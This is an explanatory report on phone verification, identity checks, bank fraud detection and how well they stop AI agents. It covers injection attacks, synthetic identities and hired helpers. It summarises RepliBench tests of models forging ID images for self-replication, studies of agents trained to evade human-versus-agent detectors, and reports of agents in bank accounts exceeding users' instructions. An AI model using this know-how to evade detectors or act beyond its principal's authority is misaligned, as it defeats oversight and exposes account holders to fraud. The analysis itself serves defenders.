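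Supply sometimes seems to recover or move. In late September 2026, less than a year after the big raid in Latvia, police there searched addresses in Riga and seized another 150 devices with about 4,450 active SIM cards. Investigators say this network also let users open anonymous accounts, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026). After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling verifications with numbers from other countries.

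Refusing suspicious numbers at sign-up may work better than raids. A decade ago, the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% while sellers relied on free internet phone numbers. Prices rose again after Google penalised registrations that used numbers from the providers sellers abused most. Maleki and colleagues describe this episode but caution that it doesn't prove what caused the price changes.

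### What an agent adds, and what it lacks

Human fraudsters used this market long before AI agents could fill in forms, and ordinary software could already use it too. Most vendors offer an interface that lets programs check prices and stock, which is how the Cambridge index collects its data. An agent therefore adds little when buying a code. It is more useful for completing unfamiliar sign-up pages, where a fixed script would fail when the form changes, and for using the account afterwards. Roozenbeek says that a sophisticated bot can run an influence campaign through hundreds of fake accounts, and the university's announcement cites an earlier study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. An agent can also help someone use a single account to target one person.

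An agent that works for an ordinary user may not need the market. If the user has given it access to their email and text messages, it can read the verification code and finish the registration. The check still works much as intended, because the number belongs to a real customer whom investigators can find.

An agent with no money and no such access is in a much weaker position. It can probably get a free email address, but it can't buy even a ten-cent phone code without a way to pay, and a person generally has to provide the card, bank account or funded digital wallet. Free disposable numbers exist, but a service can block the ones it recognises. Anthropic's Mythos 5 once searched for a phone number it could use and failed to get one. The phone check comes close to stopping such an agent, but if anyone gave the agent a few dollars, the check would again be only a small expense.

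### Passkeys, attested devices and carrier checks

Services also have financial reasons to stop verifying users by text message. Each message costs money to send, and fraudsters trigger floods of codes to collect a share of the fees. Okta's *Wide-scale, opportunistic SMS pumping attacks target customer sign-up pages* says that services can remove this risk entirely only by switching to another method, and recommends passkeys. Okta sells login systems, so it may benefit from this advice, but passkeys do have a security advantage.

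A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager keeps the private key, and the service stores the public one. At each login the service sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. A fake website can trick a user into revealing a code but not a passkey. The signature proves that the holder of the same key has come back. It doesn't prove that an account belongs to a new person, because anybody can make another passkey for free. A passkey therefore limits sign-ups less effectively than a phone number does.

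Device attestation restores some scarcity. The device presents a signed statement, backed by its manufacturer, that it is genuine hardware or is running an unmodified app. Software that imitates a phone should fail this test. Maleki and colleagues note that attestation lets a service count devices instead of accounts, but that one device can still enrol under several identities. If a service allowed one account per device, 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 devices, which are far more expensive than 10,000 verification codes. The limit would do little to stop a harasser who needs only one account, since most people who want to harass somebody already own a phone. Attestation also can't show whether a person or an agent is operating the device.

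In a carrier-based check, the site asks the mobile network to verify the number instead of sending a code. The carrier confirms that the phone making the request is using the SIM card for the number the visitor gave, and it may also report whether that SIM card has changed recently. This makes it harder to pass by having someone in another country read out a code, and a recent change can reveal that a thief has taken over a customer's number. The check doesn't identify the person holding the phone. The SIM cards in a farm are also genuine, so a carrier that confirms only the match between card and number could approve them.

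## Document and face checks under know-your-customer rules

The law generally requires banks, card issuers and cryptocurrency exchanges to identify customers before opening accounts for them. Most websites, email providers and forums have no such duty, and few would identify users voluntarily, because every extra step at sign-up drives some visitors away. Those that do ask for documents usually want to check a user's age or return a locked account to its owner.

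In the US, the Customer Identification Program (CIP) Rule requires a bank to have a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. The bank collects a name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a US customer, the number must be a taxpayer number, such as a Social Security number, according to a regulators' text reproduced in RegAlert's *FIL-26-2025* (2025). The bank can then check these details against an identity document, other records, or both. The rule doesn't prescribe a selfie or a liveness check, so two banks can both comply yet present very different obstacles to an AI agent.

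Since an agent can't be the customer itself, it has to apply in the name of its principal, a willing third party, or a stolen or invented identity. If the principal has agreed, the check has correctly identified the customer. Proposed "know-your-agent" checks would also identify the software.

### From typed details to manual review

Remote checks vary by firm but often start with a data match, in which the firm compares the details the applicant typed with records from credit bureaus, government agencies or other sources. A match shows that someone with those details is on file, but not that the applicant is that person. For this reason, *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does not count knowing a Social Security number as evidence of identity.

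Next, the applicant photographs a driver's licence or passport. Software reads the text and checks whether the layout and details fit that type of document. NIST's *Digital Identities* (2026), a draft guide for banks, says that holograms, raised lettering and tiny print offer far less assurance in a photo than on a card that a clerk can hold and tilt. It also warns that generative AI can produce pictures of licences realistic enough to pass document scanners.

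The applicant then takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. This shows whether the two pictures have the same face, but not whether the face belongs to a real person. A liveness check is supposed to address this by testing whether a person is really in front of the camera. Some liveness checks analyse the picture without asking the applicant to do anything, and others ask for an action, such as turning their head.

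Sanctions screening compares the customer's name with lists of people and organisations that the firm may not serve. It depends on the earlier steps, because an invented person is unlikely to be on any list. Finally, an employee may review applications the software couldn't settle. An employee who sees only the same pictures as the software can't tilt the card to inspect it either.

One good set of matching pictures could pass both the document check and the face comparison, so the two checks are not independent. Some identity checks have no face comparison. At the lower two of its three assurance levels, for example, NIST allows a service to verify an applicant with a code sent to a postal address or phone number.

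### Fakes shown to a camera and fakes that replace its signal

An impostor can use generated media to attack a face check in two broad ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows something to a real camera, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen playing a video. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's signal, so the software receives pictures the camera never took.

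Software for detecting presentation attacks can look for traces that paper, screens and masks leave when a camera films them, such as glare, edges or an oddly flat face. An injected video may have none of these traces because nobody had to film it off a screen. Security Magazine notes that liveness checks remain effective when a user faces a camera directly, but not every input arrives that way. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell, likewise says in the Communications of the ACM article that a server receiving a fingerprint scan can't be sure the scan is genuine.

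The standard tests cover presentation attacks and injection attacks separately. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, a laboratory presents fakes to the camera and counts how many get through. A product could stop every fake and still accept an injected signal, because this test doesn't include injection. A 2024 European specification, whose scope is summarised in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection. A proposed international standard, described in ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, would test injection defences and check that legitimate users still get through, but would leave presentation attacks to the older standard. A bank that wants to know how a product handles both attacks therefore needs both sets of results.

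NIST (2025) released the final version of its revised guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The revision added controls for injection and forged media, as NIST's *Let's Get Digital* explains. Against injection, NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* suggests authenticating the camera, protecting the connection between the device and the server, and checking incoming video for signs of forgery. It does not treat AI as a separate threat, on the grounds that the controls address particular attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI.

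Several of the general requirements are also relevant to agents. An identity service has to run a fraud programme, defend itself against bots, and check that the applicant has not died. It must also prevent failed applicants from working out which of their details matched official records. This makes it harder to learn from a rejection, which matters when an agent can keep applying.

The guidelines bind US federal agencies, while banks must follow the CIP Rule and may use the guidelines voluntarily. Services can also seek certification. The Kantara Initiative, which assesses identity services, published its criteria for the identity-proofing volume in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Certification shows that a service has the controls NIST asks for, but it doesn't measure the share of forgeries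 that get past them.

### How well the checks catch forgeries

Vendors often publish counts of the attacks they have blocked. These counts are a poor measure of security because they leave out successful attacks and rise when a vendor gains customers.

Independent testing is more informative, but its scope can be narrow. NIST (2023) measured how accurately software could detect presentation attacks on faces in ordinary two-dimensional images, without special hardware. The test did not cover forged documents, injected video or the judgement of human reviewers. It also predates today's image and video generators, so its error rates would be weak evidence of how well software detects current forgeries. According to Biometric Update's *NIST shifts focus from mobile driver's license technology to adoption*, Bill Fisher, a security engineer at NIST, says that generative AI has overtaken some biometric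 tools less than five or ten years old.

Official fraud totals don't show how often deepfakes get past identity checks. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, linked $212 billion in suspicious activity to identity-related fraud in 2021 and as much as $394 billion by 2023, according to NIST. These totals measure suspicious activity rather than money lost, and they don't separate deepfakes from stolen passwords or ordinary forged papers. In November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes after banks reported more suspected cases, many of them involving fake identity documents. The alert is good evidence that criminals were using deepfakes against identity checks by then, but it doesn't show how often they succeeded.

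A bank needs to know more than a detector's accuracy, because when forgeries are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for accounts and 100 of them use forgeries. The detector catches 95% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 3% of the honest applicants. It flags 95 forgeries and 297 honest people, so about three quarters of the flagged applicants are honest. If the bank rejected everyone flagged, only five forgeries would succeed, but it would also turn away the 297 honest applicants.

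If employees review the flagged applications and judge 80% of both the honest ones and the forgeries correctly, they approve about 238 honest people but also 19 forgeries that the software had caught. This raises the number of successful forgeries from five to 24. A bank could reduce this problem by giving reviewers information the software didn't have, such as from a live conversation or a call to the office that issued the document.

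At a 24% success rate, an impostor would have a 56% chance of opening at least one account in three independent tries. However, retrying is riskier than with a CAPTCHA, because each failed application leaves the bank with a face, a document and device details that it can compare with later applications.

### AI models and a simulated identity check

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, included an identity check in its 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*. The benchmark measures skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help, including getting access to money. In the know-your-customer (KYC) task, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photo of a made-up identity card that would satisfy a simple checking system. The check was simulated and involved no real bank or identity vendor.

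All seven models failed the task completely. Many of the cards looked too simple to be convincing. The same models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and the best one had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the benchmark's 20 task groups. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using traditional financial systems without human help.

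That conclusion was reasonable in early 2025 but is a poor guide to today's models. Image generators improved soon after the test, and AISI expected scores on the KYC task to rise substantially. Elsewhere in the benchmark, some models failed because they refused a task or gave up early, so low scores don't always mean that a model lacked the ability.

In December 2025, AISI reported newer results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI gave no separate figure for the KYC task. It found that models were best at the early stages of copying themselves, including getting money and computing power. But the 2025 models were already good at getting computing power when they failed the KYC task, so a good average doesn't show that they had learned to pass it.

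Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could pass a real bank's checks. The task called for two still pictures, whereas a bank may also require live video, compare the applicant's details with official records and check the phone's history. AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world. Failure was more informative, because a model that can't fool a simple check is unlikely to fool a stricter one. Models have now improved so much that the benchmark no longer provides grounds for that reassurance.

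### Invented people and thin credit files

An applicant can also invent a person instead of impersonating a real one. This is called a synthetic identity, and it combines real and false details, such as a genuine identification number and a made-up name. NIST gives the example of a credit card opened under a fake name to create a credit file. That file can then help the invented person pass another lender's data match.

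An invented person can get credit because many real people also have thin credit files, meaning records with very few entries. Many young adults, recent immigrants and people who have never borrowed have no history of loans or bills either. A lender that refused everyone with a thin file would turn away a lot of honest customers, but a lender that accepts some of them will occasionally accept an invented person.

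Synthetic identities can also last longer than stolen ones, because there is no real victim who might notice a strange bill and call the bank. The compulsory check for deaths catches someone using a dead person's details but misses a wholly invented person. NIST's other countermeasures are to collect identity documents, compare the details with reliable records, and match the applicant's face to the document. Generated pictures weaken the face check, because a generator can supply different faces for fifty invented people, while someone who used their own face for all fifty would risk a match between applications.

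A convincing credit history takes time to build, so a synthetic identity is usually not worth the effort for someone who wants to harass one person. It is more useful to organised fraudsters, and perhaps to an agent with no principal that needs a bank account for a long time. If investigators trace money to such an account, they cannot use the name on it to find who or what opened it.

### Checking a signature instead of a picture

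Governments can make forged pictures much less useful by digitally signing identity data. A modern passport has a chip containing the holder's details and photo, and the issuing country's digital signature. A phone can read the chip, and software can check the signature. If a forger changes even one letter of the name, the signature no longer matches.

The chip in a passport gives a bank a photo it can trust, but the bank still has to check that the applicant is the person in the photo. It usually does this with a selfie, and an impostor with a stolen passport could try to defeat that check by injection, which means feeding the software a fake image in place of the camera's.

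A mobile driver's licence is a digital version of a US state licence, kept in a phone's wallet app. The state digitally signs the licence data, and the credential works only with a cryptographic key tied to the holder's phone. When a bank asks for certain details, the holder sees the request, unlocks the credential with a PIN, face or fingerprint, and agrees to share them. The bank then checks that the state signed the data and that the right phone sent it. The holder can withhold details the bank doesn't need, and the state can cancel the credential if the phone is lost.

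The table lists some of the threats in NIST's guidelines and their main countermeasures. The last column is a judgement about what would change if a bank accepted only mobile licences.

| Threat | Main countermeasures | What a mobile licence would change |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Check the details against reliable records; examine security features | A forged picture becomes useless, because it has no valid signature |
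| Stolen identity | Compare faces; check liveness; notify the real person | The thief needs the victim's phone and a way to unlock the licence |
| Synthetic identity | Collect documents; check records; compare faces | The invented person first needs a licence from a state |
| Injected video | Authenticate the camera; analyse the video | The attack loses its target if the bank no longer needs a selfie |
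| Real person tricked into applying | Warn applicants; train staff to notice distress | Very little, because the person and the licence are both genuine |

The signature moves some of the risk to the licensing office. If an official issues a licence to an impostor, every bank that checks the signature will accept it. If the holder unlocks the licence with a PIN, the PIN doesn't show who typed it. The banks working with NIST wanted states to issue licences more consistently, and standard ways to confirm that the person presenting a licence is its holder.

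A mobile licence also won't stop a holder who wants to give an agent access. Juels says credentials based on government documents make users more accountable but don't ensure that a person, rather than AI, is acting. This may be good enough for a bank, which mainly needs to know who is responsible for the account.

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*, issued with the staffs of four other agencies in September 2026, confirms that a US bank may accept an unexpired mobile licence for an account opened in person or online. The bank needs technology that can read the licence, and it must still consider any signs of fraud. The answers create no new duties. McConvey (2026), in *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance*, reports that the consultancy Anderson Insights also warned that banks' compliance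 obligations remain.

The technical guidance is still in draft. On 19 November 2026, NIST released two updated volumes, one for organisations in general and one for financial institutions, which are open for comment until 20 December. NIST's *Updated Draft Guidelines* (2026) lists new material on cancelling credentials, applications made entirely on one phone, and the other fraud controls a bank should keep. Five of the ten largest US banks took part in the project. Following the final guides will be voluntary.

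Adoption may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Millions of Americans have a mobile licence, but NIST (2026) acknowledges that there are still few ways to use one. People have little reason to get a licence that banks don't accept, and banks have little reason to pay for the equipment until more customers have one. In *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses*, Pape (2026) asks whether banks can read these licences at all. Government services may help by giving people another use for them. Login.gov, the sign-in service for US federal agencies, now accepts mobile licences from Google and Samsung wallets, partly to counter deepfakes, according to Will (2026) in *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification*.

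For now, a bank that accepts mobile licences will probably have to keep accepting photographed documents too, or it would turn away everyone without a mobile licence. An impostor can therefore submit a photographed document instead. Mobile licences make honest applications faster and safer, but they won't stop many forgeries until banks stop accepting photographed documents or check them much more strictly.

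### Where identification is strongest

KYC is strongest around regulated accounts, especially when money is about to leave the system. A bank can delay a payment, ask for more evidence or freeze an account, so a forgery that gets past the first check may still fail later. In NIST's demonstration, customers present their mobile licence again before a high-risk transaction. This helps because a check made only at sign-up can't show who is using the account a year later.

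Pay-outs offer another chance to catch an impostor, because an agent that earned money on a marketplace under a false name would still need somewhere to receive it. PYMNTS's *Banks Explore Ways to Verify Customers Without Starting Over* (2026) reports that the payments company Plaid and the identity company ID.me combine a digital identity check with a separate check on who owns the receiving account. An agent without a principal would struggle to pass such a check unless it could produce a convincing forgery or get a person to help. It might avoid the check by taking payment in a stablecoin wallet that it controls.

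Identity checks can also protect the person an impostor claims to be. NIST recommends sending a notice to a confirmed address when somebody goes through a check, so a victim could learn that a stranger has applied in their name. This works only if the service has a reliable address for the real person.

Outside finance, someone who wants to send threats or publish a person's private details will rarely face any of these checks. If they need to spend money, they can use a bank account they opened years ago. The bank knows who they are, which may help the police afterwards, but its identity check did not cover what they would later buy.

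## Fraud detection and the problem of telling agents from customers

A bank checks a customer's identity mainly when it opens the account, but its fraud software runs at every login and payment. The core of that software is a risk engine, a program that estimates how likely a session or payment is to be fraudulent. It doesn't require customers to solve a puzzle or show a document, so most notice it only when it holds up a payment.

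### From signals to a decision

A risk engine first collects signals. The browser reveals details of the device, which can show whether the customer has used it before. The network address gives a rough location and often shows whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. The page can record typing rhythm and pointer movements. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security industry turned to such behavioural signals as bots became more sophisticated. The bank then adds its own records, such as the age of the account, the usual size of payments and the people the customer has paid before.

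Commercial engines usually combine these signals with machine-learning models, but a simpler calculation shows the principle:

odds of fraud = starting odds × r1 × r2 × r3 …

Each r is a signal's frequency in fraudulent sessions divided by its frequency in honest ones. Suppose one session in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. A visitor uses an unfamiliar device (r = 5), connects from a data centre (r = 4) and has an account that is one day old (r = 10). Multiplying the starting odds by each r gives 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. If the account were ten years old instead, with an r of 0.1, the probability would be 0.2%. The multiplication assumes that the signals are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a customer who buys a phone on holiday has a new device and an unfamiliar network at the same time.

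The score then has to lead to a decision. If p is the probability of fraud, L the bank's loss from a fraudulent payment and C the cost of turning away an honest customer, refusing is cheaper than approving when:

p > C / (C + L)

With a $180 loss and a $20 cost, the break-even point is 10%. Many services also have a middle band, in which a payment triggers a step-up check such as a code sent to the customer's phone. These checks annoy customers, so firms ration them. PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026) reports that 61% of surveyed firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments.

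Agents weaken the middle band in particular. An agent that can read its user's text messages can also enter the code sent for a step-up check, and the bank may take the correct code as proof that the customer is present.

### What gives an agent away

In the CAPTCHA tests by Song and colleagues, agents often reached the right answer in a way that broke the rules for a valid attempt. In May 2026, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues reported a broader test of the same idea in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 100 people and kept the results of 97. They also ran three agents, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through the whole set 50 times each.

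The set included two kinds of CAPTCHA. In one, the visitor picks matching pictures from a grid, and in the other, the visitor selects every square that contains part of an object. People and agents did about equally well (t(98) = −0.29, p = 0.77). If the two groups had the same true average, a gap at least this large would appear 77% of the time. The result is a little surprising because Zhang and colleagues found models far behind people at selecting squares. The difficulty or scoring of the puzzles presumably differed. Click patterns still distinguished people from agents, who differed in the order in which they clicked the squares and in how often they switched rows or columns.

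Agents matched people's performance on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained one classifier on the results alone and another on how the participant worked. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen agent a more agent-like score than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tasks | AUC from results alone | AUC from the way of working |
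|---|---|---|
| 13 on which agents matched people | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 on which they did not | 0.80 | 0.87 |

An AUC of 0.88 is good evidence of a real difference between people and agents, but it isn't enough for a bank to block anyone. If their scores followed bell curves of equal width, a classifier with this AUC that wrongly flagged 1% of people would catch only about a quarter of agents. Combining several tasks should help, though each takes the customer up to a minute. Three of the four researchers also work for Proof of Human, a company that may have an interest in the result, judging by its name.

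To test what happens when a model adapts to the detector, Rmus and colleagues then trained open models to imitate people on three text-based decision tasks and counted how often a detector classified them as human. Commercial agents without this training passed at most 20% of the time. Models trained to reproduce the habits that the detector measured passed 66% of the time on average, and the largest passed 90.5% of the time. When the detector measured other habits on the same task, the average fell to 39%, and on a different task it fell to 20%.

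A service can therefore gain a lot by keeping its signals secret and changing them. A 20% pass rate is still too high if an attacker can keep trying. None of the adaptation tests involved CAPTCHAs or banking sessions, where an agent also has to move a pointer and respond to a changing page.

### A detector with no category for agents

In a study published in July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues argue that many detectors misclassify agents because they recognise only two kinds of visitor, humans and bots. To test this, they took human sessions from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, generated 5,000 artificial bot sessions, and recorded 1,025 real sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Claude's ten tasks included filling in a form, logging in, reading Wikipedia and dragging objects across a page.

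Two detectors that had to choose between "human" and "bot" labelled 39.1% and 34.5% of the real agent sessions as human, and a third mislabelled 30.0%. A fourth caught every agent, but Choudhary and colleagues consider its success brittle because it relied on coincidental signals, such as missing scroll events. When they added "agent" as a third category, the detectors identified every agent session in all 30 runs.

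The detectors also caught every agent when Choudhary and colleagues disguised how the pointer moved, even with recordings of real people's movements. The disguise failed because the software that controlled the browser doesn't produce the same stream of small events as a physical mouse. However, the detectors had learned to recognise a widely used automation tool, and an agent that operates a computer by other means may not leave the same trace. The result may not carry over to banking apps either, because phones use touch instead of a pointer.

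Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bots were simulated, and say that results involving the bot category hold only for that simulation. They regard the 39.1% and 34.5% figures as unaffected because the humans and agents were real. That seems too generous, since the two-category detectors learned what a bot looks like from the simulated bots, and detectors trained on real ones might have set the boundary between the two categories elsewhere. The perfect scores also call for some caution. The people were solving CAPTCHAs while the agent was doing other things, so some of the difference between them may come from the tasks.

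Choudhary and colleagues tried 9,401 combinations of signals and found that two signals were enough to catch every agent in their test, with 99.4% of the "agent" labels correct. However, a third of the test sessions were agents. The rest were roughly 300 humans and bots, so 99.4% means about one of them was wrongly labeled. If the same error rate applied to a million sessions with only 1,000 agents, the detector would wrongly label about 3,200 other visitors, and only about a quarter of its "agent" labels would be correct.

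### What a flag is worth

The calculation is worse for a bank that wants to find malicious agents. Suppose it has a million sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious agents and the rest are people. Its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It flags 950 agents and 9,990 people, so only 8.7% of its flags are right. In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

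share of flags that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

For half of its flags to be correct, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate from one person in 100 to about one in 1,050.

Now suppose that 200,000 of the million sessions come from legitimate agents paying bills or checking balances for customers. A detector of automation will flag them too. The table compares it with a detector of harmful behaviour that has the same error rates.

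| Visitors | Sessions | Flags for automation | Flags for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Honest agents | 200,000 | 190,000 | 2,000 |
| People | 799,000 | 7,990 | 7,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 0.5% | 8.7% |

The automation detector works as designed, but 99.5% of its flags are for harmless visitors. Collecting more data on pointer movements won't fix this, because an honest agent and a malicious one may run on the same model and control the browser in the same way. As honest agents become common, fraud detection has to identify harmful behavior rather than automation.

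A share of 20% is probably too high for most banks today. American Banker's *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* reports that Nuvei, a payments company, found only 19% of consumers willing to let AI complete a payment for them, and some of those may not have done so yet. But even with 10,000 honest agents in the million, only 4.7% of the automation detector's flags would be correct.

Harm is also harder to define than automation. A login from a data centre is suspicious when only people use the site, but a legitimate agent may also log in from one. The bank therefore has to rely more on what the visitor does after logging in, such as adding a payee, raising a limit or changing the phone number that receives security codes. Customers also have legitimate reasons to do these things, so a harm detector may well have a higher false-positive rate than the table assumes.

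Because only 8.7% of flags are correct, refusing every flagged session would be a bad policy, but a step-up check may be reasonable. Suppose the check stops 80% of the flagged malicious sessions and 5% of the flagged honest ones. The bank then blocks 760 malicious agents and about 500 honest visitors, so about three in five of those blocked are malicious. The other 240 malicious agents get through, including 50 that the detector never flagged.

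### The banks' response in autumn 2026

Several large banks chose a simpler policy and refused agents altogether. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 22 October 2026) reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Customers had given most of these agents their passwords and permission, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. In other cases, agents phoned call centres or took actions that seemed to go beyond what the user had asked.

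Mills reported that Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) describes the banks as "detecting and deleting" agents, but Mills originally reported only blocking and restricting. A bank can end an agent's session but generally cannot delete a program that runs on someone else's computer. It is also uncertain how many of the agents were out of control. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

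Within a week, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) also blocked outside personal agents from online banking and other services that require a login, a spokesperson confirmed in BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). BMO, another large Canadian bank, said it didn't allow agents to use its digital services or carry out transactions. According to an internal RBC memo, which named Meta's agent, Muse, the bank banned agents because they might do things clients didn't expect and might expose it to legal liability. 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese report, describes the memo and also how the brokerage Charles Schwab was intercepting unauthorised agents that tried to move clients' money.

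A commentary in Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares agents with Zelle, the US system for instant transfers between bank accounts. Fraudsters tricked Zelle customers into sending money that was hard to get back, and banks, regulators and customers argued for years over who was liable. An agent that misreads an instruction could start a similar dispute, which would also involve the AI company.

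Banning all agents changes which flags count as correct. In the example above, a bank with such a ban would be right to flag the 190,000 honest agents, so 96% of its flags would be correct instead of 0.5%. The detector would be no better at finding thieves, but the bank would no longer need to tell authorised agents from malicious ones. According to Mills, banks find that distinction difficult. One executive said they struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access to the account on its own.

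RBC accepts that its ban may disappoint a small portion of its clients. That portion will grow if more people use agents, and customers who want to keep using them will have a reason to choose ones that are hard to detect. A ban also stops only the agents that the bank detects, so those that pass for people keep their access. Mills reports that most banks are therefore allowing read-only access or moving towards it, which would let an agent look at balances and transactions but not move money. Banks could enforce such permissions more easily if agents identified themselves with a cryptographic signature.

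The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned that AI lets criminals carry out impersonation and account takeovers quickly and at scale. In its article on the OCC's report, PYMNTS says that when a supplier's bank details change, the bank should check whether the name on the new account matches the intended payee and whether the supplier asked for the change. Both checks test for a particular kind of harm, regardless of whether a person or an agent sent the request, so they would work the same way however many customers used agents.

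### Small payments and messages aimed at one person

Even a detector designed to find harm will mostly find the kinds of harm in its training data. Banks train their detectors on payments that customers later disputed and accounts that the banks closed for fraud. Someone who pays for a service in order to harass an ex-partner won't dispute the payment, so the bank's records will show it as an honest purchase.

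The signals are also reassuring when the harasser's agent makes a $60 payment from the harasser's own account. The account is ten years old (r = 0.1), the device is familiar (r = 0.3) and the connection comes from home (r = 0.5). With the same starting odds as before, the estimated probability of fraud is about one in 67,000. The estimate is right in a sense, because nobody has stolen anything. A threshold low enough to stop this payment would also stop nearly every other payment.

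Under the break-even formula, the bank has little financial reason to look for such payments, because L is only the bank's own loss. If the payment is genuine and the customer has the money, L is close to zero, however badly the purchase harms somebody else. A bank might still act for legal or ethical reasons, but it would have to add those to the calculation.

Messaging services have a similar problem. Bulk spam stands out because one sender contacts thousands of strangers, or because thousands of messages share the same text or link. An agent that sends one person eight messages in two weeks, each with different wording, produces neither pattern. Scanning for threatening words may miss a message that mentions the recipient's street and the time their children leave school. The recipient understands the threat, so their report is probably a much better signal of this kind of abuse than anything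 in the sender's behaviour.

Detection is more likely to work when the attacker wants the target's own money. The bank knows what the victim normally does, so a first payment to a stranger for ten times the usual amount can stand out. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) warns that AI raises the risk of both large attacks on financial infrastructure and small, targeted fraud that can empty individual accounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas observes that realistic personalisation makes scams harder to detect. A victim who believes the scammer's story will also pass the step-up check. American Banker's article on Visa quotes a warning that the most dangerous fraud looks legitimate because the customer authorises it.

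### Removal after the fact

A service that misses an attack at first may still be able to limit the damage quickly. US law protects banks from civil liability when they share certain customer and transaction data with each other, and the Dallas Fed says this lets them freeze accounts or stop fraudulent transactions in real time. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC, FDIC encourage banks to share data on fraud* that in July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation encouraged banks to use guidance that extends this protection. Mills says banks are also making "day after" plans to secure accounts or restore customers' access following an agent incident.

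Some scam victims get their money back. PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) reports that recovery rates were 22 percentage points higher among these victims than among those who reported elsewhere. Reporting to a bank may not explain the whole difference, because victims may be more likely to call their bank when it can reverse the payment.

Removing an account can also make the attacker's next attempt harder. The attacker loses the account's age, history and contacts, and has to start again with one that looks risky. In the earlier example, replacing a ten-year-old account with a day-old one raised the estimated probability of fraud from 0.2% to 17%. For someone who has spent weeks building a false persona to win one person's trust, losing the account may be a bigger setback than paying for another.

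A fast response helps only if somebody notices the attack in time. According to PYMNTS survey figures, 43% of scam victims had made or authorised a payment within an hour of first contact. A bank can sometimes recall that money the next day. If a platform takes a day to delete a post containing someone's home address, people who have already copied the address will still have it.

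## People who pass the checks on an agent's behalf

A real person can pass a CAPTCHA, phone code or identity check and then let somebody else use the result. This weakness has little to do with AI, and making the check more accurate doesn't fix it. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would have the same problem. If a bank had a face-matching system that never made a mistake, a helper who applied with their own passport and face would still pass every time. The bank would learn who opened the account, but not who would use it afterwards.

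A service can make helpers harder to rely on by checking the same person repeatedly. A helper who solves one puzzle is soon done, but one who has to show their face before every large payment must stay available, can ask for more money each time and has more chances to back out. Limiting each person to one account also makes lending an identity more expensive, because the helper gives up their own account.

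### Helpers before AI agents

People sold this kind of help long before agents could buy it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reviews the earlier research. A 2010 study found people solving CAPTCHAs for as little as $1 per thousand, which is still the lowest price today. Other researchers found that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. Merchants who sold ready-made accounts had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, and earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months.

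Bank accounts are harder to mass-produce, so criminals use other people's. A money mule lets someone else move money through their verified account, sometimes without knowing the source of the funds. Europol said police in one international operation in 2023 identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, about 23 mules per recruiter, and arrested 1,013 people.

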